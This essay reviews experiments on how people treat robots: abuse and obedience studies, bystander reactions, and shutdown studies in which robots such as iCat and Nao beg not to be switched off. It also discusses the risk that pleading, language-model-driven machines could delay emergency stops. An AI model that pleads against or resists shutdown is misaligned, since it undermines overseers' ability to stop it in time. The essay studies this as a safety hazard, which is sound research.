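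The ranking of the robots is also shaky, because viewers did not reliably see the Unitree robot as more human than the two-legged one. This undermines Yang and colleagues' claim about the uncanny valley, the hypothesis that things that look almost human are unsettling. They treat the two-legged robot as the almost-human case and argue that its eeriness made people more protective. Their best evidence is the number of angry expressions, but viewers of that video averaged 0.42 each, so most showed none. They also say that people felt significantly more guilt about the Unitree robot than about the spider, although the p-value in their table is above the usual 5% threshold.

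It isn't clear what kind of robot people saw. Yang and colleagues call the Unitree robot a humanoid when they describe their method, but "animal-like" and "four-legged" when they describe the written answers. In a later paper, the team identifies it as a Unitree G1, which is a humanoid, and one person who watched it wrote about an object that "resembles a human". If the robot was a humanoid, people compared it to an animal even though it looked like a person. That would suggest they used animal cruelty as the nearest familiar category for harming something lifelike that can't fight back.

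### How moral outlook shapes the reasons

The later paper, *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), looks at why people objected. It almost certainly uses the same participants as the first paper, so the two should count as one experiment. The number of people, average age, gender split, average anger and test of perceived humanness all match, although the researchers cite the first paper as earlier research without mentioning an overlap.

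Participants had filled in a questionnaire about their moral values. The researchers subtracted each person's score for loyalty, authority and purity from their score for care and fairness, and called the result "progressivism". They then split the participants into "high" and "low" groups at the midpoint, which was 1.63, so even many in the "low" group scored higher on care and fairness than on the other three values.

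The differences in people's reactions to the robots did not vary significantly with moral outlook. People low and high in progressivism both dismissed protection for the spider robot. For the other two robots, people low in progressivism tended to judge the attackers' character: "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" People high in progressivism also condemned the attackers and were more openly upset, but when discussing laws they considered future possibilities, for instance that robots might one day be sentient. These themes come from the researchers' reading of written answers, so they are better evidence of how people argue than of how many people make each argument.

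In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed people 16 clips of a human and a robot being abused in identical ways, and found no significant difference in how moral people thought the abuse was. That would fit the idea that people are mainly judging the attacker, since the victim's identity should then matter less. People can feel less for the robot and still disapprove just as strongly of the person kicking it.

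### From a feeling to a demand

The written answers show that people can be angry about a robot being hurt without wanting a law against it. Of the 68 people low in progressivism who saw one of the two more human-like robots, about 40% supported some form of protection and 60% opposed it. They answered just after watching a video that many found painful, when support was probably near its highest. Nobody asked them what the rule should cost, or whether it mattered more than rules against cruelty to animals.

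YouTube comments show a similar gap. Three of the sentiment-analysis tools gave matching ratings to 39,031 comments about humanoid robots, and the negative ones included the phrase "stop robot abuse" 56 times. Other commenters surely said the same thing in different words, and some of the 56 were probably joking. Even so, writing "poor robot" is very different from asking a legislator to act.

People's reactions to short videos are better at predicting which incidents will embarrass a company than which laws will pass. When the robotics firm Boston Dynamics released footage of staff shoving its robots to demonstrate their balance, viewers' comments focused on the shoving, though much of the footage showed other things. A firm can respond to such comments by changing its next video, without a new law.

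Viewers could also see whom to be angry at, since each video showed a person harming the robot. When a company withdraws a robot or a chatbot, it usually does so remotely, and people don't see anyone to blame. Reactions to a robot being kicked are therefore of little use for predicting how people will respond to a shutdown. They are more relevant to rules against mistreating robots in public. Even people who think a robot feels nothing might support such rules for the sake of the humans watching.

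## Whether people will hurt a robot themselves

People who feel sorry for a robot will often hurt it anyway if an experimenter asks them to. In *Robot Abuse* (2005), Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues asked 20 students and employees of a Dutch technical university to teach word pairs to a Lego robot. The participants had to punish each mistake with an electric shock 15 volts stronger than the last. As the voltage rose, the robot shook its arms harder and its speaker played lines such as "Please, please stop" and "My circuits cannot handle the voltage". Whenever a participant wanted to quit, the experimenter urged them to continue, up to three times. The participants showed compassion for the robot, but all 20 went on to the maximum of 450 volts.

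### Comparing the robot with Milgram's human victims

The procedure copied the obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962. Milgram's participants believed they were shocking another person, the "learner", who was really an actor and received no shocks. Bartneck and colleagues compared their result with a figure of 40% for Milgram's participants, while Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues (2020), in *Punishable AI*, compared it with 65%. Both figures are right, because Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, give the results of each, including the four that differ in how close the participant was to the learner:

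| Version | Where the victim was | Gave the maximum shock |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | In another room, not crying out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Voice feedback | In another room, crying out | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Proximity | In the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Touch | In the same room, with the participant holding the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Robot | On the table in front of the participant | 20 of 20 (100%) |

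The 65% comes from the version without feedback. The 40% comes from "Proximity", the version Bartneck and colleagues set out to copy, and is the fairer comparison because the victim was in the room in both experiments. Nobody refused with the robot in front of them, which is striking because Milgram's participants obeyed less the closer they were to the learner.

The gap is too large to put down to luck, whichever figure one uses. Even against the 65% version, if people were equally willing to shock a robot and a human, the chance that all 14 refusals would come from the people shocking a human would be only about 1 in 750.

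The two experiments differed in more than the victim. Milgram recruited members of the American public, while the Dutch participants came from a technical university some forty years later. Rossmy and colleagues also note that participants questioned whether electric shocks do anything to a robot. The sample of 20 people was small. If 14% of the population would refuse, an experiment of this size would still find no refusals about one time in 20.

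Researchers have drawn different lessons from a similar experiment with a virtual character. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, put people in an immersive virtual environment and asked them to shock a character they knew wasn't real. Most gave the strongest shock. Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, suggest that people may be more willing to hurt a virtual character than a person. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, cite the same experiment as showing that people responded as if the victim were real. Both could be right if people felt much as they would with a real victim but gave the shocks anyway.

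### Hammers and broken legs

Participants can doubt that an electric shock damaged a robot, because it leaves no visible marks, but they can see the damage from a hammer. In *To kill a mockingbird robot*, Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007) gave each of 25 design students a flashlight and a Crawling Microbug, a cheap robot that drives towards light. After three minutes, the student got a message on a laptop that the robot had not become intelligent enough. The experimenter then handed the student a hammer and told them to "kill" the robot at once, so that it could not pass on its "genes" to the next generation of robots. All 25 robots were at least scratched, and 17 broke apart or were close to total wrecks.

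The researchers had adjusted the light sensors so that 14 students got a robot that followed the flashlight well and 11 got one that drove roughly at random. Students hit the random robot 9.6 times on average and the "smart" one 3.4 times. Bartneck and colleagues conclude that a robot's apparent intelligence affects how people destroy it.

That may be true, but the number of hits is a poor measure of reluctance. Students had to keep hitting until the robot stopped moving and its lights went out, so anyone who struck hard could finish in one blow. Bartneck and Hu point out that a single heavy blow might be a mercy killing, while a string of light taps might be an attempt to do as little damage as possible. They saw both on the recordings. Students may also have held back from the smart robot because it looked more expensive. The effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Measuring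 hesitation would have been more informative, but a camera fault lost the sound for two-thirds of the students.

Many of the students seemed to feel bad about what they did. One said, "I didn't like to kill the poor boy", and another called the robot innocent. On the few usable recordings, almost everyone giggled or laughed towards the end. Some of Milgram's participants did the same, and Bartneck and Hu interpreted the laughter as a sign of stress. The students could equally have been laughing because an experimenter had told them to kill a toy.

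Rossmy and colleagues asked people to punish a robot with increasing severity, up to permanent damage. The six-legged, insect-like robot had to walk along a marked path, and participants punished it whenever it strayed, supposedly to help it learn. They scolded it in the first two rounds, dazzled it with a flashlight in the next two and snapped off its legs after that. The robot trembled when someone dazzled it or broke a leg. All 19 people with usable recordings scolded and dazzled it. The experimenter stopped three of them at the first leg, after each had hesitated three times. The other 16 carried on until the robot could no longer walk or the rounds ran out.

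Even the three may not all have refused, since the researchers counted asking a question as hesitation. But the interviews afterwards show that people's motives were mixed. Twelve of the 20 people interviewed expressed sympathy for the robot, and seven suspected that it might have feelings. Eleven didn't want to break its legs because they didn't want to destroy it, a worry people can also have about machines they don't think have feelings. Several said both that it was only a machine and that they felt they had hurt it. Most of them broke the front and middle legs on alternating sides, which kept the robot balanced and able to walk for longer.

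Bartneck and Keijsers later warned that experiments of this kind may measure obedience rather than abuse. That makes them poor evidence about cruelty, but decent evidence about how people behave when someone in charge gives them a reason to destroy a machine.

### A name and a history

Darling and colleagues timed how long people hesitated before hitting a robot. They asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small toy robot that scuttles like a cockroach, and then to hit it with a mallet. Some people first read that the robot was called Frank, was friendly and easily distracted, and liked the colour red. Others read a story about an unnamed "object" that had been around the laboratory for months, had recently escaped from the building and had behaved oddly ever since. A third group read nothing. In each group, the robot moved around for half the people and lay still for the others.

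People hesitated for 5.4 seconds on average before hitting Frank and 6.1 seconds before hitting the nameless object with a history, compared with 3.5 seconds when they had read nothing. So a history had at least as much effect as a name. These differences were barely significant, and only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction alone. The result is clearer after combining the two stories and separating the robots that moved from those that didn't:

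| | With a story | Without a story |
|---|---|---|
| Robot lying still | 6.45 seconds | 2.58 seconds |
| Robot moving | 5.05 seconds | 4.44 seconds |

The story made a significant difference only for the robot that lay still. Darling and colleagues had expected movement to increase hesitation, but overall it didn't. They suggest that some people disliked anything that moved like an insect, or that the toy's simple scuttling didn't live up to the story.

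Participants also filled in a questionnaire on empathy. Those who scored high on empathic concern, a tendency to feel compassion for others, hesitated for 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.6 for those who scored low. Among people who saw the robot lying still, hesitation rose with empathic concern if they had read a story (a correlation of 0.37) but not if they hadn't (−0.12). This is the best evidence in these experiments that people pause out of sympathy and not just because they are unsure or think the robot is valuable. It isn't conclusive, since compassionate people may also be more careful with other people's property. Hesitating a few seconds longer also doesn't mean that someone would refuse to hurt the robot.

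Darling has also described a 2013 workshop in Geneva where people refused to destroy robots. Teams named and played with Pleo robot dinosaurs for about an hour, and then the organisers produced a hammer and a hatchet and told them to destroy the robots. Nobody would do it, even to save their own team's dinosaur by destroying another team's. One man finally struck a Pleo with the hatchet after the organisers threatened to destroy all the robots unless somebody did.

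The Geneva session had no comparison group, so we can't tell what made people refuse. It could have been the hour of play, Pleo's cuteness, its price, or the other people in the room. In one version of Milgram's experiment, two actors posing as fellow participants defied the experimenter, and only 4 of 40 people then went on to the maximum shock. Once the first team in Geneva had refused, the others also had an example to follow.

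### When sparing the robot has a price

In most of these experiments, a participant who wanted to spare the robot had to defy the experimenter. Marieke Wieringa, a researcher at Radboud University, instead let people choose between doing a boring task and shaking a robot. The longer they shook it, the less of the task they had to do. According to the university's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* (2024), most people were happy to shake a silent robot, but chose the boring task once the robot made pitiful sounds.

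This design is closer to a policy question than the others because it tests what people will give up. The university's account contains no figures, so it doesn't show how much boredom people would put up with or how large a minority kept shaking. The dull task also lasted only a few minutes, so choosing it is little evidence of whether someone would pay more for a product, or give up a useful one, for a robot's sake.

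A robot's verbal protests can also deter people. *Pay Them No Mind* (Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, 2021) describes an experiment by Briggs and Scheutz in which people told a small humanoid robot to knock over a tower it had just built. People were less likely to insist if the robot protested emotionally than if it said nothing.

Wieringa concludes from this that governments should decide when machines may express emotions, not that robots need protection. She worries that companies will use fake distress to make money, for instance by selling a virtual pet that owners have to pay to feed. She doesn't want to ban such expressions completely, partly because most of her participants thought a robot should respond realistically to mistreatment, to signal that violence is not acceptable.

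### Does seeing a mind make people kinder?

The argument that a machine's cues lead to rules assumes that people first see a mind in a robot and then treat it better. Keijsers and colleagues tested this assumption directly by telling some people that a robot had its own personality, got upset when mistreated, and had felt a little nervous before its first experiment. They told others that it only imitated such reactions.

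In an online experiment with 193 people, those who read that a robot had a mind condemned its mistreatment slightly more, with an average of 3.27 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.96. Both averages are below the middle of the scale. In a second experiment, 67 people spent ten minutes with Vector, a palm-sized robot with expressive eyes. The "mind" group again condemned mistreatment more, with an average of 3.98 out of 5 compared with 3.57.

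The people in the second experiment also had a chance to belittle Vector. Each chose one of four positive reviews for the laboratory to display beside the robot at an open day. Two were condescending, and one of those said that Vector "knows he's just a silly little robot". People who had read that Vector could think and feel were no less likely than the others to choose a condescending review.

Keijsers and colleagues conclude that making a robot seem to have a mind doesn't discourage people from bullying it, but their evidence is thin. Choosing a slightly patronising review is very mild mistreatment, as they acknowledge, and 67 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. The second condescending review also called Vector "an adorable robot companion", so people may have chosen it out of fondness. That would explain why, oddly, people who chose a condescending review condemned mistreatment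 more than the others did. The experiments show that a description can change how people judge abuse, but leave open whether it changes how they act.

Harming a robot can also change what people believe about its mind. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, found that people thought a robot more capable of feeling pain if they had seen someone harm it. They found no evidence that it mattered whether the robot could detect and simulate emotions. If seeing harm has this effect, a video of an attack on a robot might persuade some viewers that it can suffer, even if they had never thought about the question before.

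### Abuse that nobody ordered

People in a laboratory know that someone is watching and want to make a good impression, so they are unlikely to bully a robot unprompted. But people do bully robots in public places. When researchers tested Robovie, a humanoid robot, in shopping centres, schools and stations in Japan, people, many of them children, blocked its way and kicked it. Brščić and colleagues (2015) responded by programming a robot in a shopping centre to move closer to the parents when children approached.

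Nomura and colleagues interviewed children who had abused the robot Robovie. According to a summary by Keijsers and colleagues, most of the children saw the robot as more like a human than a machine, and about half thought it could perceive its surroundings. This fits Keijsers and colleagues' argument that bullying requires a target that seems able to feel intimidated or humiliated. If that's right, a more lifelike robot could attract more sympathy from some people and more cruelty from others.

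Adults destroyed HitchBOT, the best-known robot victim. It was three feet tall, had pool noodles for arms, and depended on strangers for lifts. Many people in several countries had welcomed and helped it before it set out across the United States in 2015. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* (2024) reports that it covered about 300 miles in two weeks before somebody in Philadelphia tore off its head and arms.

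The attack in Philadelphia is better evidence of how few attackers it takes to destroy a robot than of human nature or the city's character, though people often read it the second way. If one stranger in 500 would wreck a robot given the chance, a robot that met 1,000 strangers would have about an 86% chance of meeting at least one who would. A few vandals can make robots unusable on a street where nearly everyone is friendly, so a company might want legal protection for its robots whatever the public feels about them.

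Some attacks have little to do with how a robot looks or what people think it feels. Popular Science reports that people have slashed the tyres of driverless cars, burned one of the cars, and kicked delivery robots. In San Francisco, residents reportedly knocked over a security robot and smeared it with faeces after an animal shelter deployed it to monitor homeless people. These attackers may have objected to what the robots were doing, or to the companies that sent them. Popular Science also mentions fear of losing jobs, and cites the neuroscientist Agnieszka Wykowska, who suggests that people ostracise robots as members of an out-group.

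People in the same building can treat the same robot differently. *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which Mutlu and Forlizzi observed a delivery robot in a hospital. Nurses in one ward adjusted their work to suit the robot and treated it well. Nurses in another ward treated it badly and locked it away when they could. The robot's appearance can't explain that difference, but its effect on the nurses' work might.

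In October 2026 the psychology news site PsyPost reported on experiments with more than 6,000 people, many of whom spent money to punish unfair algorithms. They gave up something to do harm, whereas people who took on the boring task in Wieringa's experiment did so to avoid it. People can want to punish an algorithm without thinking it can suffer. They may only need to hold it responsible, which has more to do with agency than with experience.

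### Bystanders

Most people will never attack a robot, but they may see someone else do it. Carlson and colleagues studied this with 80 people, who worked in small groups on a survival exercise. An actor posing as a group member read the group's answers to either a Nao robot or a computer with a similar face on its screen, and the machine recorded two answers wrongly. The actor responded neutrally in half the groups and insulted the machine in the others, for example by calling the robot stupid.

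Participants thought the robot had been mistreated, but not the computer, and felt more sympathy for the robot, although the insults were the same. The difference can't be attributed to the robot's body alone, because Nao also waved and hid its face as if wiping away tears, which the computer couldn't do. Carlson and colleagues asked for opinions afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have defended the robot.

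In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot…* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018), an actor verbally and physically abused Cozmo, a small toy robot, during a game with a participant, to see whether the participant would step in. More participants said they had intervened when Cozmo showed emotions during the game, but more actually moved it in response to the abuse when it had seemed indifferent. This is a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask people whether they would defend a robot.

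The participants reported more distress when the robot briefly shut down after the abuse than when it reacted emotionally or did nothing.

### What this means for predicting demand for protection

Sympathy, obedience and hostility coexist, sometimes in the same person within a few minutes, so it is risky to predict political demand from how sorry people feel for a robot. Most of the people who pitied Rossmy's robot still broke its legs because a researcher told them it had to learn. They would probably also accept a good official reason for destroying a robot, such as a safety defect.

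It is less certain how far that obedience extends beyond the laboratory. The experimenter stood nearby in most of these studies. When Milgram's experimenter left the room and could only be reached by telephone, 9 of 40 people gave the maximum shock, compared with 25 of 40 when he stayed. A recall notice is more like an instruction given by telephone than one given in person. Owners can leave it unopened, though they have little reason to unless they feel sympathy for the robot.

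Demand for laws may also rise without people treating robots better. A law mostly restricts what other people do, and the experiments by Keijsers and colleagues suggest that believing a robot has a mind makes people readier to condemn others' behaviour. Someone can support a ban on kicking robots and still shout at their own. Some supporters may care more about people than about robots. Five of Rossmy's participants worried that punishing robots could affect how humans treat each other.

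Hostility leads to different demands. People who resent delivery robots on the pavement or cameras outside a shelter are likely to ask the city to remove the machines, while the owners ask it to punish anyone who vandalizes them. A council could agree to both even if no one involved believes that a robot can be hurt.

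## Whether people will switch a robot off

People switch machines off every day, so they should be less reluctant to switch off a robot than to hit it with a hammer. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) made the decision more serious by telling participants that switching off iCat, a small robot with a cat's face, would erase its memory and personality forever.

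Each participant first spent eight minutes playing the game Mastermind with iCat, working together to find a hidden combination of colours. iCat suggested good moves to some participants and poor ones to others. It was also either agreeable, asking politely whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn. The experimenter then told the participant over a walkie-talkie to switch the robot off, and iCat started begging to stay on. To silence it, the participant had to turn a dial that gradually slowed its speech.

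All 38 people in the final analysis switched iCat off. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* reports that an observing scientist forced them to, but the experimenter was in another room and did not urge anyone on. How long they took depended on how the robot had behaved:

| | Good suggestions | Poor suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 34.5 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Disagreeable | 15.3 seconds | 11.8 seconds |

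People hesitated about three times as long before switching off the clever, agreeable robot as they did with the one that was neither. Both traits had a statistically significant effect, though only barely for cleverness (p = 0.048). The exact times are very uncertain. Only eight people met the clever, agreeable robot, and their times varied so much that the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 54 seconds.

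Bartneck and colleagues conclude that a clever, agreeable robot seems more alive. However, they inferred this from participants' hesitation and didn't ask them how alive iCat seemed. Participants might also have hesitated because they were reluctant to lose a useful partner, or because they wanted to hear what the robot would say next, since the time it spent begging counted as hesitation. Enjoyment is a less likely explanation, because people enjoyed the game less with the clever robot.

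Bartneck later told Popular Science that people hesitate particularly when a robot would lose its memory or personality. That's plausible, but this experiment can't show it, because every participant expected iCat to lose both. Every iCat also begged, so the experiment can't show how much the begging mattered either.

### A plea and an optional shutdown

Horstmann and colleagues compared a Nao robot that pleaded not to be switched off with one that stayed silent. Of the 43 people whose robot pleaded, 13 left it on (30.2%), compared with one of the 42 whose robot said nothing (2.4%).

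The difference is 27.9 percentage points, but with groups this small it could be well off. The usual formula for a margin of error is unreliable when one of the counts is as low as one, so it is better to use Newcombe's method. This starts with a separate 95% interval for each group, calculated with Wilson's formula. The interval runs from 18.6% to 45.1% for the robot that pleaded and from 0.4% to 12.3% for the silent one. Newcombe's method then combines the distances from each group's result to the ends of its interval:

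- Lower limit: 27.9 − √((30.2 − 18.6)² + (12.3 − 2.4)²) = 27.9 − 15.3, or about 13 points.
- Upper limit: 27.9 + √((45.1 − 30.2)² + (2.4 − 0.4)²) = 27.9 + 15.0, or about 43 points.

The plea almost certainly made some people leave the robot, Nao, switched on, but the share could be anywhere from one in eight to two in five. Most people switched Nao off whatever it said.

Half of the participants had a friendly conversation with Nao beforehand. It joked and talked about itself, for instance telling people who preferred pizza to pasta, "One time I ate a pizza as big as me." With the other half, it kept to the task, saying, "You prefer pizza. This worked well. Let us continue." The friendly conversation didn't significantly affect whether people switched Nao off, and it didn't make the plea more effective. But only 14 people left Nao on, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

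Among the people who did switch Nao off, the average hesitation was 10.0 seconds if it had pleaded and 4.7 seconds if it hadn't. Nearly all of that difference came from the people who had met the machine-like version:

| | Nao pleaded | Nao was silent |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly conversation | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Machine-like conversation | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

A few very long waits must have pulled the 14.4-second average above the typical time, because the standard deviation was even larger, at 15.4 seconds. Horstmann and colleagues attributed these long pauses to puzzlement, because the robot had shown no emotion until it pleaded. Still, a friendly robot seemed more unpleasant to switch off. People liked Nao better after the friendly conversation, and those who liked it better reported slightly more stress afterwards.

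People hesitated less before switching off a pleading Nao if it had been friendly. This conflicts with the natural reading of the iCat experiment, that people hesitate longer over a pleasant robot. However, iCat was pleasant in that it had good manners, while Nao told jokes and personal stories. Horstmann and colleagues also started timing the hesitation only after Nao's plea had ended.

The 14 people who left Nao on explained why in writing, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose. Two wondered whether Nao would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. So both the fear Nao expressed and its objection seem to have influenced them.

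Participants could choose whether to switch Nao off, and they lost nothing by leaving it on. These conditions were close to ideal for a plea to work, but 70% of the people who heard Nao's plea still switched it off.

The iCat participants, by contrast, were told to switch the robot off, and none refused, even though they expected the loss to be permanent. If 30% of people were inclined to refuse, the chance that none of the 38 participants would do so is about one in a million. The instruction is the most obvious explanation for the difference, but the two experiments also used different robots and pleas.

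### When the robot contradicts an instruction

In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) firmly instructed 106 Hungarian students to switch off a Nao robot after a task. For most of the students, the task involved the robot crossing a board of picture tiles. When a student was about to switch it off, Nao said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." At first, 35 of the 106 students did not switch it off.

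Őrsi and colleagues say that a third of participants complied with the robot, almost the same proportion as in Horstmann's experiment. But the 35 include people who told the experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter assured them that switching Nao off was safe and would not harm it, and after this reassurance everyone seems to have switched it off. A better summary is that a third of the students stopped to check with the person in charge, which is sensible when a machine says something unexpected.

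Őrsi and colleagues also had no silent robot for comparison, so some of the students might have asked for help without the plea.

The students took 19.6 seconds on average to decide. According to Őrsi's doctoral thesis, *Ember-robot interakciók egyes pszichológiai aspektusai*, even the fastest group took 8 seconds.

Some students had guided the robot, Nao, as its superior, some had worked with it as an equal, and others had only talked to it. Between 29% and 36% of each group left Nao on at first, and the differences between groups were well within what chance would produce. However, students who had guided the robot refused its request to stay on faster, and took longer to grant it. People might therefore hesitate less to switch off robots at work, where they usually supervise machines, but this finding comes from only 35 students.

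Attitudes towards robots may also matter, though the evidence is mixed. Őrsi and colleagues conclude that people with more positive attitudes are more likely to grant the robot's request. But in a direct comparison, the students who left Nao on did not have less negative attitudes than the others. A link appeared only in a statistical model that also accounted for how tense and comfortable the students had felt. The researchers arrived at that model by trying several versions after the first failed to fit the data, which makes chance findings more likely.

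In the same model, students who felt more tension after the plea were more likely to leave Nao on. This is nearly true by definition, because the tension score was based partly on whether students said they had been unsure about turning Nao off.

Horstmann's data are clearer evidence that attitudes matter, at least to how long people hesitate. People with very negative attitudes towards robots took about the same time to switch Nao off whether or not it pleaded. The plea slowed people with less negative attitudes and people keen on technology. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that technology enthusiasts may have been curious about what the robot would do next. If so, the people most likely to choose a job working with robots may also be the easiest to distract.

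### Children who watched a robot go into a closet

In the experiments with iCat and Nao, the person who heard the plea also had to press the button. *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) studied what children thought when somebody else overruled a robot. In the experiment, 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 each met the humanoid robot Robovie, which showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. After about 15 minutes, a researcher interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into a closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie said that this was unfair and hurt its feelings, and that it was scared of being alone in the dark, but the researcher put it in the closet anyway.

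Afterwards, 54% of the children said that the researcher had been wrong to shut Robovie away. 98% said the same about a person, and none did about a broom. Kahn and colleagues counted a child's answer as a moral judgement only if the child also said that it would be wrong in a country where people did this all the time, and gave a reason based on fairness or the robot's welfare. By that standard, 31% of the children made a moral judgement about Robovie and 74% about a person.

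Disapproval was most common at age 12 (70%) and least common at 15 (37%), so it might be lower still among adults. A larger share of the children (73%) thought it was wrong to stop Robovie's turn in the game. They had been playing too, so some may have been annoyed that their own game was interrupted.

Only about 4% of the children said anything while Robovie protested, and one example was "Woah!" This fits the experiments on bystanders, in which what people said about defending a robot did not match what they did. It is also hard for a nine-year-old to contradict a researcher in a laboratory.

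Far fewer children objected to owning or selling Robovie than to putting it in the closet. Only 14% said a person can't own Robovie, and 11% said a person can't sell it. Many evidently thought an owner could sell a robot but should not frighten it or treat it unfairly. People hold similar views about pets, and those views lead them to demand rules on treatment rather than legal personhood.

This study is weaker evidence about shutdown because Robovie stayed on in the closet and complained partly about being alone in the dark. Kahn and colleagues also didn't test a Robovie that didn't protest, so the children might have objected anyway.

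### How the shutdown looks

Shutting down a robot can be upsetting even if the robot says nothing. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) asked 40 students to sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm leaned in and appeared to follow their work. A researcher then asked each student to press the arm's power switch to "prevent overheating". For half of the students, the motors cut out all at once, as they normally do, and the arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors stopped.

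When the arm collapsed, 17 of the 20 students described it in negative terms, mostly to do with death. "It looked like it was dying," one said. When the arm folded up first, 17 of 20 described it more neutrally, for example as going to sleep. The other three used negative terms, but the one Oberlender and Erel quote thought the arm had broken down, not died.

People also say that a phone or a battery has died, so the word alone doesn't show that the students saw a mind in the arm. Their feelings are better evidence. Of the 14 students who discussed their reactions to the collapse, 11 described a negative response, and one called it "tragic". For the folding arm, 4 of 14 described a negative response. The students had spent only two minutes with the machine, which had no face or voice, although the researchers had designed its movements to make it look interested.

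The gentler shutdown made the arm seem more alive. Students rated its animacy at 3.09 out of 5 on average when it folded up and 2.68 when it collapsed. They also rated the arm that folded up more intelligent (3.61 compared with 3.05) and somewhat more likeable. So a company that makes its robots "fall asleep" may spare users some distress but also strengthen the impression of life that caused the distress. Users might find it harder to scrap the robot or erase its memory later.

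The ratings could have a simpler explanation. Students gave them after the shutdown, and a limp arm looks less alive than one that has just folded itself up. To check this, researchers would need to restart the robot and ask people about it again.

The students also pressed the switch before they saw what it did, so seeing the collapse can't have affected their decision, though it might affect the next one. Oberlender and Erel note that nobody has tested how people respond after switching a robot off many times.

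### Stopping a machine in an emergency

In the shutdown experiments, nobody was in danger and a pause had no consequences. When a machine is dangerous, a pause before stopping it can matter as much as a refusal. Suppose a robot arm is moving towards a worker at 25 centimetres a second. If the person at the stop button hesitated for an extra 5.3 seconds, the difference Nao's plea made, the arm would travel another 1.3 metres.

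Real operators would probably be much faster than Horstmann's participants, who had no reason to hurry. A visible threat to a person is a strong reason. *Somatic Safety* (2025) includes a transcript of a real emergency stop at a workshop where dancers performed with robot arms. One woman's only job was to watch an arm with her hand over a red button. When the arm changed direction and swung towards a dancer's legs, she cut the power about two seconds later, then said "sorry". It's unclear from the transcript whom she was apologising to, but her apology suggests that stopping a machine can feel awkward even when the machine is silent and the decision is right.

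Pleas are probably a greater risk when the danger is unclear, such as when an arm drifts slightly off its path or a household robot has a fault that its owner can't see. A plea then has more time to work, and the operator has a defensible reason to wait. The machine-like Nao is a closer model for this than the friendly one, because people don't expect industrial equipment to express fear. Manufacturers have little reason to build an arm that begs, but language models now run some robots and can produce sentences that no designer wrote, and some companion chatbots already try to keep users from leaving. EU law requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or something similar, but someone still has to use it in time.

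*A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast with Human Decision*, an older study, is a good starting point for testing whether people will switch a robot off. Researchers programmed an industrial robot arm to run past its expected stopping point, then measured how far it travelled before a person pressed a button to stop it and how often people failed to respond at all. Distance is a better measure than hesitation time alone because it shows whether the arm would have hit someone.

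Researchers could repeat this with trained operators and a dummy in the arm's path. When the arm malfunctioned, it would plead not to be stopped, say something neutral of the same length, or stay silent. The neutral sentence is needed because any unexpected speech might distract an operator. If operators took longer to stop the arm after the plea than after the neutral sentence, the plea's content would explain the extra delay. If both delayed them equally compared with silence, the cause would be distraction, and a rule against industrial machines talking during a fault would remove it.

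The researchers should time people from when the arm goes wrong, rather than from the end of the plea, and should include those who never press the button. They would also need to vary how obvious the danger is, since a plea might make no difference when the arm is heading straight for the dummy's head but a large difference when it is only slightly off course.

The experiment would need many more participants than the original's nine. If 2% of operators failed to stop a silent arm and 10% failed to stop a pleading one, researchers would need roughly 135 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

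## How human-like machines change trust and obedience

A plea from a machine can slow down someone who is trying to stop it. But people often don't try, because they rely on the machine more than its performance warrants, which researchers call overtrust.

Liking a robot, saying you trust it, and relying on it don't always go together. In experiments covered by the review *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), some people liked or enjoyed robots that made mistakes more than flawless ones, even if they rated the faulty robots worse. Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2025), in *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation*, separate trust as an attitude from trust as behaviour, such as handing a robot a task, and point out that a feature that improves the attitude may not change the behaviour. A safety regulator should care most about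 behaviour, because a person who distrusts a faulty machine but follows it anyway is still in danger.

### Following a robot that has just failed

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire to see whether people would follow an unreliable robot. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. Once the volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer came out, the robot was lit up and pointing towards the back of the building, away from the marked exit the volunteer had come in through.

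All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it get lost. With a group that small, the true rate of refusal could be well above zero. If 20% of the population would refuse, a group of 13 would still contain no refusers about one time in 20.

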